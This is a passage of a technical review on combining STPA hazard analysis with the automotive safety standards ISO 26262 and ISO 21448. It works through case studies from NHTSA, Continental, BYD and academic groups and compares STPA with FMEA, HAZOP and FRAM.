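The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) became interested in STPA while examining car electronics in general. A National Academy of Sciences study that it had sponsored warned that faults in software and electronics may leave no physical evidence for investigators, and recommended that NHTSA become more involved in the industry's safety standards. NHTSA set up a research programme on vehicle electronics and, in 2014, asked for public comment on the safety and security of electronic control systems. Mallya cites that request as a sign of the agency's interest in STPA.

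NHTSA also commissioned research from the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, part of the US Department of Transportation. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) compared ISO 26262 with five other standards, including the US military's system safety standard and the aviation industry's guidance on software. The military standard defines a hazard as any condition that could lead to death, injury or damage, whereas ISO 26262 includes only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Van Eikema Hommes objected that this could leave out accidents in which two systems interact dangerously while each works as designed.

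The comparison also found weaknesses in the analysis methods that ISO 26262 lists. Brainstorming and checklists depend on what the participants have seen before, so they are least reliable for new technology. Van Eikema Hommes shared Leveson's doubts about using FMEA and fault trees on software-intensive systems. She described STPA as a promising alternative, but noted that engineers had applied it to few cars and that its results depend on the analyst's knowledge. ISO 26262 does not mention STPA, but manufacturers may use methods other than those it lists.

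In one example from the comparison, a driver leaves a highway on a tightly curved exit ramp with adaptive cruise control on. The system keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but because of its front radar's limits, it may not slow down enough on the curve to avoid hitting that car. Using examples from the standard's annex, Van Eikema Hommes rated the hazard S3 for severity, E2 for exposure and C0 or C1 for controllability, since the annex treats the loss of a driver-assistance system as easy to cope with. These ratings give QM, so the standard would require no safety measures for a collision that could kill someone, unless the same hazard rated higher in another situation.

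Van Eikema Hommes questioned the evidence for C0 or C1, because experience in aircraft cockpits shows that people who share control with automation can get into trouble. Where no valid statistics exist, the most conservative course is to rate by severity alone. That would move the exit ramp case from QM to ASIL D, along with every other potentially fatal event, however rare or easy to avoid. An engineering team would avoid underrating hazards, but it would again have the long unranked list that STPA produces on its own.

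### The McMaster mapping

Mallya's thesis became the basis of *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 Compliant Process*, a paper by Mallya, Pantelic and colleagues on how the two procedures fit together. The paper begins with vocabulary, because an engineer who uses a term from one procedure in the other can easily change its meaning.

They read the word "hazard" in ISO 26262 more broadly than Van Eikema Hommes did. The standard counts "unintended behaviour" as a malfunction, and they thought this might cover flawed requirements and unplanned interactions as well as broken parts. They could not be certain, because the standard defines neither "unintended behaviour" nor "design intent". If the designers of the cruise control knew and accepted the radar's limits, it is hard to call its behaviour on the ramp unintended. ISO later published a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that occur without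 any malfunction.

The two procedures are also meant to prevent different outcomes. In ISO 26262, harm means only injury to people, which is narrower than a loss in STPA. Mallya and colleagues found no agreement on whether an ISO 26262 hazard analysis should include the driver, whereas an STPA control structure would normally include the driver as a controller.

They then matched the results of each STPA step to the documents that ISO 26262 requires:

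| STPA result | Use in ISO 26262 |
|---|---|
| Losses | Part of the description of what a hazardous event leads to |
| Hazards | Hazards at the level of the vehicle |
| Control structure | Extra detail for the definition of the item |
| Constraints from hazards | Safety goals |
| Unsafe control actions | Hazards that the first list missed |
| Constraints from unsafe control actions and their causes | Functional safety requirements |
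| No equivalent | Hazardous events, the three rating classes and the ASIL |

Mallya and colleagues added steps to STPA to fill the last row. When analysts link a hazard to a loss, they also write down the situations in which the hazard could lead to that loss. They combine hazard and situation into a hazardous event, describe its consequence, and rate the event as the standard prescribes. Mallya stresses in the thesis that the rest of STPA did not need to change.

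Their example came from a large car maker. It concerned the battery management system of a plug-in hybrid, a car with both a combustion engine and a battery that the owner charges from the mains. The system connects the battery to the rest of the car by closing a set of switches called contactors. In simplified form, the analysis runs like this:

1. **Hazard:** the vehicle slows down when the driver did not intend it to.
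2. **Hazardous event:** this happens on a highway, and a fast vehicle hits the car from behind.
3. **Rating:** the injuries could be fatal (S3). Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time on highways (E4). At least 90% of drivers could usually avoid the harm (C2). The sum is 9, so the event receives ASIL C.
4. **Safety goal:** the battery system must supply power to the vehicle when required. The goal also has ASIL C.
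5. **Unsafe control action:** the battery's control module sends the command "close contactors" too late while the combustion engine is not working.
6. **Requirement:** the module must send the command within a set number of milliseconds after another controller requests it.
7. **Cause:** the module lacks the computing resources to process signals fast enough.
8. **Further requirement:** the module must have enough resources to process signals at the required speed.

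The late command is dangerous only when the engine is out of action, since otherwise the engine can keep the car moving. The rating doesn't reflect how rarely the engine is out of action, because E4 covers only the time the car spends on highways. The ASIL is set for the hazard, and every unsafe control action that leads to the hazard gets the same ASIL, however rare the dangerous context is.

Analysts can also lower a rating by describing situations too finely, and the standard warns against this. Suppose a team divides "driving on a highway" into wet and dry, day and night, uphill and downhill. Each situation may take up less than 10% of the car's operating time and fall from E4 to E3. For the battery example, the sum would drop from 9 to 8 and the rating from C to B, although the car would be no safer. STPA analysts routinely divide contexts finely to find out exactly when a command becomes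 dangerous, so a team that combines the methods has to keep those contexts out of the exposure rating.

Mallya and colleagues published only an excerpt of the battery analysis, because the car maker owned the details. The analysis is good evidence that STPA can supply what ISO 26262 requires with modest extra work. They did not test whether the combined procedure found hazards that the car maker's existing methods had missed. They also said that engineers lacked principles for doing STPA well on cars, such as for deciding how detailed a control loop should be.

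### STPA before and after the rating

Two papers from 2017 built on this kind of mapping. Suo, Yako and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating STPA into ISO 26262 Process for Requirement Development*, focused on what happens as safety requirements accumulate. Engineers have to divide responsibilities among a car's components and revisit the division whenever the analysis produces a new requirement.

Suo and colleagues drew up a map of the combined process and a meta-model, which specifies the kinds of record an analysis contains and how they relate. They wrote the meta-model in SysML, a standard notation for diagrams of engineered systems. It connects STPA results to the ASIL-rated goals from HARA and helps engineers choose an architecture that meets those goals. This keeps HARA's results connected to the design without changing the ratings. Because each car maker runs its safety process differently,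 Suo and colleagues also gave guidelines for building software tools on top of the model.

Engineers at Continental, a large German car parts supplier, worked with the University of Stuttgart on a fully self-driving vehicle. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) split STPA into two parts and did HARA between them. In the first part, the team identified accidents (their word for losses) and hazards and drew up a control structure. They used these results to define the item and start HARA, which gave them hazardous events, ASILs and safety goals. They then used the HARA results in the second part of STPA to find unsafe control actions and their causes.

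Each method supplies something the other lacks. ISO 26262 gives engineers no systematic way to define the item, but STPA's control structure shows them the item's boundaries. STPA gives little guidance on what to include in a controller's process model, and HARA's list of situations helps with this. At Continental, the list suggested that the driving software must keep track of the type of road, such as highway, intersection, city or parking.

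The team identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 scenarios. In one hazard, the car loses steering control because it receives a wrong value for torque, the turning force that drives the wheels. The team rated this hazard S3, E3 and C3 on a highway, which gives ASIL C. The safety goal was that the car must not lose steering control on a highway. In a related unsafe control action, the driving software fails to give the motion controller a valid path while the car is going too fast on a highway. One possible cause was poor communication with the remote computers that send the car data.

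The 176 hazards are far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommended in the STPA handbook a year later. Many of the published examples include a cause in the hazard, as the steering example does with the wrong torque value. Others, such as "receives wrong environmental model data", describe only a cause. Under the handbook's rules, an analyst would record the loss of steering control once and leave its causes for the fourth step. The total is therefore high more because of how the team wrote its list than because of how many dangers it found.

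The ratings raise two further problems. The team gave every hazardous event C3 because nobody in a fully automated car is expected to take over, so one of HARA's three scales no longer distinguishes between events. The team also rated highway driving E3, while Mallya and colleagues, who had a different vehicle in mind, rated it E4. That difference of one class in how common highway driving is would have raised the loss of steering to ASIL D and required Continental to develop its steering more strictly.

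Abdulkhaleq and colleagues called STPA effective and efficient but did not compare its results with those of another method. They planned a study with Continental's safety engineers to learn more about its benefits and limits. They also warned that turning STPA results into a functional safety concept requires a high level of expertise in both methods.

In *Application of STPA methodology to an automotive system*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by Abdulkhaleq in the same Stuttgart group, Abidi Nasri (2018) built STPA into the HARA used at the car maker Daimler and applied the result to cruise control. The analyst first identifies unsafe control actions, then rates the hazardous events that belong to each one. This gives a finer ranking than assigning the same ASIL to every command that leads to the same hazard. Abidi Nasri reported finding more causes of accidents than Daimler's earlier analysis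 had, and described the method as easy to learn. Only two Daimler experts evaluated it, so their approval is encouraging but is little evidence of how a whole engineering department would manage.

### From a pedal to a safety goal

NHTSA's research programme went on to apply STPA itself, naming it and HAZOP as its methods of hazard analysis for safety-critical control systems. In a series of reports, Volpe analysts followed the concept phase of ISO 26262 for electronic throttles in cars with different kinds of engine. The report by Becker and colleagues on electric cars is detailed enough to trace one function from an unsafe command to a rated safety goal.

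In a car with an electronic throttle, a sensor measures the position of the accelerator pedal, and a control module calculates how much torque to request from the motor. If the driver presses the accelerator and the brake together, the module enters an override mode that gives the brake priority and limits the torque.

To find the unsafe control actions for "enter override mode", the analysts chose three variables: whether the driver is pressing the accelerator, whether the driver is pressing the brake, and whether the car is travelling at 10 miles per hour or more. For each of the eight combinations, they asked whether it would be hazardous to give the command, withhold it, or give it too early, too late or incorrectly.

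Writing out every cell of such a table would produce a very long list with many overlaps. The analysts shortened it with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a procedure for simplifying logical expressions. In four of the eight combinations, for example, the driver is not pressing the brake, and entering override mode is hazardous because the car would lose power for no reason. Speed and accelerator position do not change this, so the single statement "the module enters override mode when the driver is not pressing the brake" can replace all four.

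The opposite mistake leads to one of the most serious ratings in the report:

1. **Unsafe control action:** the module does not enter override mode when the driver is pressing both pedals and the car is travelling at 10 miles per hour or more.
2. **Hazard:** uncontrolled propulsion, which means that the car accelerates without the driver intending it.
3. **Hazardous event:** this happens at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, and the car hits another vehicle or leaves the road.
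4. **Rating:** S3 for possible deaths, E4 because cars often drive in these conditions, and C3 because braking may not be enough to regain control. The sum is 10, which gives ASIL D.
5. **Safety goal:** the design must mitigate uncontrolled propulsion above a certain acceleration and duration, to the standard of ASIL D. The report leaves both limits for later.

The analysts rated controllability as C3 for cars with rear-wheel drive and C2 for cars with front-wheel drive. C2 would have given ASIL C, but they kept the more severe rating because the report covers electric cars in general.

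The analysts then looked for causes. In a closely related unsafe control action, the module increases the torque while it is already in override mode. This might happen without any part breaking, because another system in the car, such as adaptive cruise control, requests more torque and the module responds. The matching requirement is that the module must ignore all such requests while the override is active. This requirement has ASIL C, one level below the goal, which ISO 26262 allows when independent measures share the task.

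The team's FMEA nearly identified the same problem. It listed an "arbitration logic fault", an error in how the module chooses between competing requests, as one cause of excessive torque. The STPA entry is more useful to a programmer because it specifies the mode in which the error matters and the request that triggers it. But an engineer following up the FMEA entry could have found the same flaw.

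### What the extra causes contain

Becker and colleagues used HAZOP and STPA to find hazards, then FMEA and STPA to find causes:

| Method | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 19 functions | 132 malfunctions |
| STPA, unsafe control actions | 13 control actions | 95 unsafe control actions |
| FMEA | Functions of the throttle and connected systems | 30 failure modes with 90 causes |
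| STPA, causes | 95 unsafe control actions | 1,048 causes |

The team identified similar vehicle-level hazards with HAZOP and STPA and merged them into one list of seven. STPA revealed no class of hazard that HAZOP had missed. It contributed more to the list of causes, where it produced more than eleven times as many entries as the FMEA.

Most of those entries are less novel than the total suggests. The analysts checked the system's components and connections against a list of 26 prompts. Two of the prompts, "external disturbances" and "hazardous interaction with other components in the rest of the vehicle", account for 618 of the 1,048 causes. They cover things like moisture, vibration, heat and electromagnetic interference, so the same kind of disturbance can be listed again for each component it might reach. Errors in software logic, incorrect process models and conflicting commands, which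 STPA is supposed to be especially good at finding, together account for 74.

The 74 entries may still be valuable if they include design errors that would otherwise have reached the road, but the analysts worked on a generic system and had no finished car in which to check. They combined the results of both methods with industry experience to write 202 example requirements. Of these, 112 belong to the functional safety concept of ISO 26262 and 90 go beyond it, although Becker and colleagues noted that later stages of the standard might have captured those 90 anyway.

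*Functional safety assessment of a generic accelerator control system* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2018), a companion report on fuel cell hybrids, lists the same totals of 7 safety goals and 202 requirements. The systems are similar and the team used the same procedure, so the series is best treated as one extended application of STPA rather than several independent tests.

### Ratings without data

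ASIL ratings do help STPA users decide what to work on first. In the electric car study, three of the seven hazards received D, three C and one, electric shock, B. Engineers could then rank the 95 unsafe control actions by the ratings of the hazards they led to. The team also found that a narrower context can justify a lower rating. Uncontrolled propulsion is ASIL D in general, but only B when the car starts from a standstill, because a collision at low speed does less harm. An engineer designing a hill-holder, which stops a parked car from rolling backwards, could therefore work to ASIL B.

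This order is only as reliable as the ratings it is based on. Volpe's analysts disagreed about exposure and controllability, and for two of the seven hazards, insufficient propulsion and insufficient deceleration, the ASIL varied with the analyst. A change of one class in either rating usually moves the ASIL by one level, so such a disagreement can change the requirements for every unsafe control action under the hazard.

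Better data could settle some of these disputes. NHTSA's crash databases contain statistics on severity, and recordings of ordinary driving could show how much time cars spend in each situation. Becker and colleagues found no public statistics on controllability. Van Eikema Hommes had explained that such statistics are hard to obtain because drivers' reactions depend on the particular warnings and controls in front of them. The tests therefore need a detailed design, but engineers assign the ASIL before they have one.

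## Automated driving and hazards without a malfunction

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 assume that a system's intended function is safe. That is usually reasonable for a throttle, but much less so for a car that steers itself by camera. Even when the camera works and the software runs as written, low sun can hide the lane markings and the car can drift out of its lane. The car can also hand the steering back to a driver who thinks the automation is still on. The cruise control that follows too closely on a curved exit ramp is an early example of this kind of hazard.

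ISO (2022) deals with such cases in a second standard, ISO 21448, which began as a provisional specification in 2019. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency may lie in the specification, for example if the designers left out an uncommon road sign, or in performance, for example if a sensor's range is limited. ISO kept the definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 but replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a hazard does not require a malfunction.

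An insufficiency does no harm until some circumstance, which ISO calls a **triggering condition**, brings it out. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system misclassifies a road sign as a car ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the software's limited accuracy, and the triggering condition is the features of the sign and its surroundings that led to the error.

ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse. A driver who switches on a highway function in a city, where the car then ignores a stop sign, sets off the dangerous behaviour directly. A driver who falls asleep while supposed to be watching the road doesn't cause the car's mistake but can't correct it either. What the driver is supposed to do depends on the level of automation:

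| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over when the automation cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, within a set time |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, everywhere | System | System |

ISO 21448 lists STPA as one of many methods for finding triggering conditions, and an annex contains extracts from a worked example, according to *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023). The example stops at a list of causal factors and doesn't develop them into loss scenarios. Graubohm and colleagues think stopping there could confine analysts to insufficiencies they already know about.

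They also reject the annex's use of "hazardous behaviour" to mean an unsafe control action. Hazardous behaviour is a movement of the car, while an unsafe control action is usually an error in what one controller sends to another or to an actuator. If the brake command comes late, the late command and the car's failure to stop are separate entries in the analysis.

### Driver and automation at one steering wheel

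An invented example shows how STPA deals with a handover. A Level 2 system keeps a car in the middle of its lane on highways, and the driver has to watch the road. The hazard, H-1, is that the car leaves its lane when nobody intends it to. Two controllers act on the steering:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What its process model has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Steer, switch the automation on or off | View of the road, feel of the wheel, dashboard symbols and chimes | Whether the automation is steering |
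| Lane-centring software | Steer, stop steering, alert the driver | Camera images, force on the steering wheel | Where the lane is, whether the driver is ready to steer |

Analysts often put the human at the top of the diagram, as they would an operator who supervises a factory. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) argues that this does not suit cars, because a driver with lane-keeping assistance also shares the low-level work of steering. The paper proposes a separate model of vehicle control and an STPA-inspired method to go with it. An analyst who draws the driver only as a supervisor will think of commands such as "switch off", but may miss that the driver's grip on the wheel can work against the software's correction.

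Taking "steer" through the four categories gives this unsafe control action, among others: *the software stops steering on a bend while the driver is not steering* [H-1]. One loss scenario for it runs as follows:

1. Low sun washes out the lane markings on a bend. The camera is working as built, but the software can no longer locate the lane.
2. The software hands over in this situation if the driver is ready, which it judges from the force on the wheel. The driver's hand is resting there, so the software's process model becomes "driver is steering".
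3. The software stops steering. A dashboard symbol turns from green to grey and a chime sounds.
4. The driver takes the chime for a phone message. The driver's process model is still "car is steering".
5. Nobody steers, and the car leaves its lane.

In SOTIF terms, the low sun is a triggering condition, and both the camera and the check on the driver have performance insufficiencies. The safety constraint is that the software must not stop steering until the driver has actually taken over. Designers could meet this constraint by having the software check for steering movements that follow the bend, since a resting hand applies force without making those movements.

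That isn't enough, because the same four categories also reveal the opposite danger, that the software keeps steering after it has lost the lane. Once the markings are gone and the driver is inattentive, neither command is safe, so the designers have to keep the car out of that state, perhaps by having it slow down and alert the driver while the camera can still see some of the road ahead.

A handover can also fail when the driver initiates it. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) describes an unsafe control action in which the car swerves during a lane change while the automation does not respond to the driver's request to take over. The hazards in that study are psychological, such as the driver's stress. ISO 21448 does not cover them because it deals only with physical injury, but STPA can be used to analyse them.

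### Where the driving situations come from

*Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, by Hawkins, is in the automotive pages of the University of York's guidance on the safety of autonomous systems. It names HAZOP and STPA as the two techniques that analysts most commonly adopt for autonomous driving, but gives no usage figures. Like Van Eikema Hommes, Hawkins has doubts about the techniques that ISO 26262 suggests, mainly because an automated car can meet so many different situations.

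Neither HAZOP nor STPA removes that difficulty, since Hawkins's procedure requires the analyst to define the relevant situations first. Hawkins also calls the search for causes the hardest part of STPA, because it relies on engineering experience rather than a systematic method. STPA can also produce a very large number of results. In a study of automated lane centring for NHTSA, analysts applied seven HAZOP guidewords to 24 functions and found 113 malfunctions, while STPA produced more than 1,000 causal factors.

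Graubohm and colleagues take the objection further, arguing that STPA contributes little even to finding hazards, because the analyst has to write them down in the first step. Engineers may already know all the hazards of an established kind of machine, but automated driving is too new for that. They see STPA as a way to explain how known hazards come about, which is much the same purpose as a fault tree's.

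In their own trial, they analysed a Level 4 vehicle for a single hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian. Before looking for unsafe control actions, they had to work out which movements of the car could produce the hazard. They settled on two: the car does not brake to a stop for a pedestrian in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards a pedestrian nearby. STPA gave them no way to check whether they had forgotten a third, and if they had, they would also have missed every unsafe control action behind it.

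The team identified 14 unsafe control actions for the two movements. It set aside two that involved remote human operators and wrote 103 loss scenarios for the other twelve. Of these scenarios, 55 concerned SOTIF. Most of the others were failures of control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. The team linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions, such as low sun that dazzles the sensors. Some conditions were relevant to more than 40 scenarios.

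Graubohm and colleagues also drew on the trial to defend STPA against other researchers' complaint that its lack of guidance leads to random brainstorming. They found the search for causes systematic, because each step starts from a specific dangerous behaviour and depends less on what one expert remembers. They did not resolve how to check that an analysis is thorough or whether the method scales. Scaling is a serious concern, because a single hazard produced 103 scenarios.

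One reply to the objection is to put another method in front of STPA. Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (2025), did this for a driverless shuttle approaching a bus stop in Braunschweig:

1. They drew a graph of the intended behaviour. It connects things in the scene, such as the bus stop sign and a pedestrian's position, to inferred facts ("someone is waiting") and then to a manoeuvre ("keep lane and stop").
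2. They applied HAZOP-style keywords to the graph. "Provided incorrectly", applied to the manoeuvre, gives a shuttle that leaves its lane, drives over the kerb and comes too close to the people waiting. "Not provided", applied to the fact that the bus stop is valid, gives a shuttle that stops in the wrong place, where another vehicle may run into it from behind.
3. They turned each hazardous behaviour into an unsafe control action of the whole vehicle. At that level, they argue, the two terms do mean the same thing.
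4. They required every loss scenario to name at least one triggering condition and one functional insufficiency. In the kerb example, snow covers the kerb and the designers had not allowed for covered kerbs.

The graph lets a reviewer see which situations the analysts considered, but it does not guarantee that they considered the right ones. Snow enters the analysis only at the last step, when the analyst questions the control system's assumptions about the road, so somebody still has to think of it. Ahlbrecht and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee a complete specification for a vehicle in open traffic, and describe the bus stop example as a simplified demonstration that does not show whether the approach scales.

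Analysts can also take situations from existing catalogues of driving scenarios and from NHTSA's reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, as *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* suggests. These are good sources for situations that someone has already met or imagined, but ISO 21448 also asks manufacturers to evaluate the risk from *unknown* hazardous scenarios, and no catalogue can be enough for those. Engineers at the Chinese car maker FAW and the firm Omnex have proposed using STPA to characterise both known and unknown scenarios at Levels 3 and 4. But Yang, Di and colleagues name choosing a suitable control structure as a key challenge, so that approach also depends on a judgement the analyst makes at the start.

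### A whole-car analysis at BYD

Car makers usually apply ISO 26262 to one system at a time, although several systems can move a car sideways. Front and rear steering do, and so does stability control, which turns the car by braking its wheels unequally. At the Chinese car maker BYD, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, combined STPA with HARA for the car as a whole. Their procedure has five stages:

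1. Divide the car's functions into five groups: forward motion, sideways motion, vertical motion, energy, and body accessories such as doors and wipers. List the hazards for each group.
2. Draw one control structure per group, with the driver at the top.
3. Find unsafe control actions using the four STPA categories and two additions: a command of the wrong strength, and a correct command that the actuator carries out wrongly.
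4. Place each unsafe control action in specific driving situations, rate it for severity, exposure and controllability, and record whether it needs SOTIF work.
5. Look for causes around the control loop, and write a safety requirement for each.

The worked example is sideways motion. It has four hazards, including unintended sideways movement and loss of the ability to move sideways. There are six control actions: the driver and the driving automation can each steer or brake, and two lower controllers operate the steering and brake actuators. The team published ratings for three unsafe control actions, each in two situations:

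| Unsafe control action | Situation | Ratings | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation does not steer when it needs to | Highway bend, concrete barrier | S3, E4, C1 | B |
| | City bend at night, pedestrians at the roadside | S3, E4, C2 | C |
| Steering controller steers without any request | Straight highway, vehicle in the next lane | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| | City side street, oncoming vehicle | S3, E4, C3 | D |
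| Driver steers too briefly | Country bend at night, steep slope | S3, E2 | None |
| | Highway bend, just after taking over from the automation | S3, E4 | None |

Rating each command separately distinguishes the faulty steering controller from the automation that fails to steer. But the driver's error is not a malfunction, so it receives no ASIL, even in the highway case, where it directly follows a handover. The only other mark is a yes or no for SOTIF, and all three commands received a yes. The procedure therefore does not rank the hazards that involve no malfunction.

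The C1 in the first row is also questionable. It means that a driver going 90 to 120 km/h on a bend beside a concrete barrier can simply take control. That may be true of a driver who is alert and knows that the automation has stopped steering. But one cause that Zhong and colleagues list for this command is ambiguous feedback that leads the driver to switch the automation off by accident, and such a driver wouldn't know that anyone needed to steer. With C3 instead of C1, the rating would rise from B to D. Monkhouse, in a doctoral thesis at York on shared control, reports that a workshop on automated driving identified a need to re-examine the concept of controllability for this kind of driving.

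The list of causes is the strongest part of the study. The causes given for the automation failing to steer include a loose connector, a camera facing strong backlight, a network intruder who alters sensor data, and a driving model trained on too little data. Each is labelled as a matter for functional safety, SOTIF or cybersecurity, so all three teams can use the same analysis. Another cause can arise when two systems both work as intended. Stability control brakes the wheels unequally, and the resulting turn conflicts with the automation's steering. An engineer who analysed the steering alone could easily miss this. Under the resulting requirement, designers must evaluate such conflicts and define the functions well enough to avoid them. The requirement is weak because it does not specify which system should take priority.

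Zhong and colleagues report that STPA found 67.7% more causal factors than FMEA in one application and 42.1% more than a fault tree in another. The paper describes neither application and provides no data, so readers cannot tell whether the additional factors were new dangers or repeats of the same few. The paper's prompts list vibration and electromagnetic interference under several parts of the control loop, which can inflate the count, as it did in the Volpe study.

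### Learned perception

BYD's requirement for the poorly trained driving model is "sufficient training" and enough testing to reduce unknown scenarios to an acceptable level. This is reasonable but gives an engineer little to act on. With ordinary software, an analyst can trace a wrong output to a line of code or a missing requirement. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so the cause may lie in the data, the training or the design of the network, none of which appears in a diagram of the car on the road.

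*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often road vehicles. In 17 of them, the researchers modified STPA or combined it with another method. Only two covered the system's development as well as its operation, and none examined the internal workings of the learned component.

Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that adds control loops for four stages in the life of a learned model: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. It treats the developers as controllers and their decisions as control actions. It also divides the network into layers and treats each layer as a part that can go wrong.

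The DeepSTPA paper demonstrates the method on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Ordinary STPA identifies that the system may fail to give the right braking signal. DeepSTPA adds unsafe control actions by the developers, such as writing an incomplete reward function. If they reward the software for only some of its goals, it may learn to neglect the others. DeepSTPA also covers problems inside the neural network, such as a layer that scans the image too coarsely and so passes on too little information.

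The developers' loops are useful, but Qi and colleagues overstate their novelty when they write that the original STPA could not identify these actions. A standard control structure can already include the manufacturer and its engineers, though most analysts leave them out. The loops inside the network are new, but harder to justify. An unsafe control action is by definition a command that is safe in one context and dangerous in another, whereas "scans too coarsely" describes a fixed property of the design. The resulting safety requirements, such as more varied training data, are standard practice in machine learning, and an engineer might well have adopted them without a hazard analysis.

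The team's test of DeepSTPA was not demanding. They filled in a table themselves to compare it with an earlier published STPA of emergency braking. They judged that ordinary STPA identified hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but that DeepSTPA took more time and was more complex. They called the result unsurprising, since a larger diagram contains more control actions. They did not check whether any of the added causes had led, or could lead, to a braking failure in the trained system.

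Other researchers have made smaller additions to STPA. Zimmermann's master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart reproduces a 2022 taxonomy of the reasons a neural network may give a wrong output, and a diagram that links those reasons to loss scenarios. The taxonomy and diagram give the analyst better prompts for the fourth step, much as the 16 user-interface categories did for medical devices, while leaving the network as a single box in the control structure. Molloy (2022) instead started from established safety analysis, chose guidewords for the ways the environment or a learned model can mislead a perception system, and illustrated them with a partial analysis of a road vehicle.

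## How STPA compares with older methods, and what it costs

Leveson and her colleagues have long argued that STPA finds dangers that older methods miss. Much of their early evidence came from space and aviation. Analysts who applied STPA to an uncrewed Japanese cargo spacecraft found every cause in the fault trees that had supported its certification, as well as others, including flaws in the software and in how the parts fitted together. Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and wrote 19 safety requirements that appeared in neither of the two official analysis documents.

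*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) summarises these comparisons and points out that people involved in developing STPA carried them out. The STPA teams also analysed the spacecraft and the flight procedure after someone else had already done so, and a second analysis of any system tends to find something more.

### One braking system, two analysts

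Sulaman and colleagues, who worked outside Leveson's group, compared STPA with FMEA on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA in 2014. Beer, a consultant with 20 years in industry, then did an FMEA from the same documents without reading the STPA results. Sulaman matched the two sets of results item by item, and Beer checked the matches.

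The FMEA produced 21 hazards and the STPA 22. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 from the FMEA, because two of them were broad enough to cover two FMEA entries each. That leaves 11 hazards that only the STPA identified and 8 that only the FMEA did. (The paper's text gives 9 instead of 11, apparently by subtracting 13 from 22, but its own list of matches shows 11.) Sulaman and colleagues sorted the hazards into five types and published percentages, which convert to these counts:

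| Type of hazard | STPA only (11) | FMEA only (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A hazard can belong to more than one type, so the columns add up to more than their totals. In the rows for software, interaction and human hazards, the first column is slightly higher than the second in two, but the numbers are too small to mean much. If STPA were much better at finding these hazards, the first column should be much higher in all of those rows. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods produce similar results.

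Each analyst also missed something serious. The FMEA list left out the car braking for no reason because of a false collision signal, and the STPA list left out the manual brake failing to take over when the automatic one fails. No entry on Beer's FMEA worksheet had a higher risk priority number than that brake failure. STPA did better on causes because it gave more detail. For example, it listed a missing or delayed signal for most hazards, while the FMEA mentioned communication errors only occasionally. The Volpe throttle study followed the same pattern.

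Leveson could fairly object to how Sulaman applied her method. Several of the 14 "commands" in the analysis are sensor readings, which the STPA handbook would treat as feedback. Some of the hazards are component failures, such as the loss of the object detection system. All three controllers are electronic, and an analyst who leaves out the driver as a controller is unlikely to find human errors. An STPA done this way is close to an FMEA, so the similar results are unsurprising. But most companies that adopt STPA won't have its developers on hand either, so the results an ordinary analyst gets also matter.

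### Adding FRAM to the comparison

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) compares the four methods on a similar braking system. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, is the main alternative to STPA among methods that look at whole systems. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish specialist in human factors, devised it in the 2000s. It is based on the idea that accidents and successes both come from the small adjustments that people and machines make all the time.

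An analyst using FRAM lists the functions a system performs, such as "detect obstacle", "warn driver" and "apply brakes". Each function has six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The output of one function becomes an aspect of another, which links them into a network. The analyst then asks how each function normally varies and whether several variations could combine. For example, rain might delay detection by a fraction of a second while the driver reacts a little slowly and a damp road lengthens the stopping distance. Together, these ordinary variations could cause a crash.

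STPA would also cover these conditions, but the analyst finds them by asking when a particular command would be unsafe. FRAM has no hierarchy of controllers and doesn't require the analyst to identify an unsafe command. This suits work that depends on many people adjusting to one another, but it gives a designer less direct help in writing requirements for a controller.

Sun and Li judged the four methods with the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a model of why people take up new tools. They discussed the advantages of each method and whether the methods could be combined. Their criteria concern whether engineers would adopt a method, not how many dangers it would reveal in a braking system.

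### Controlled comparisons

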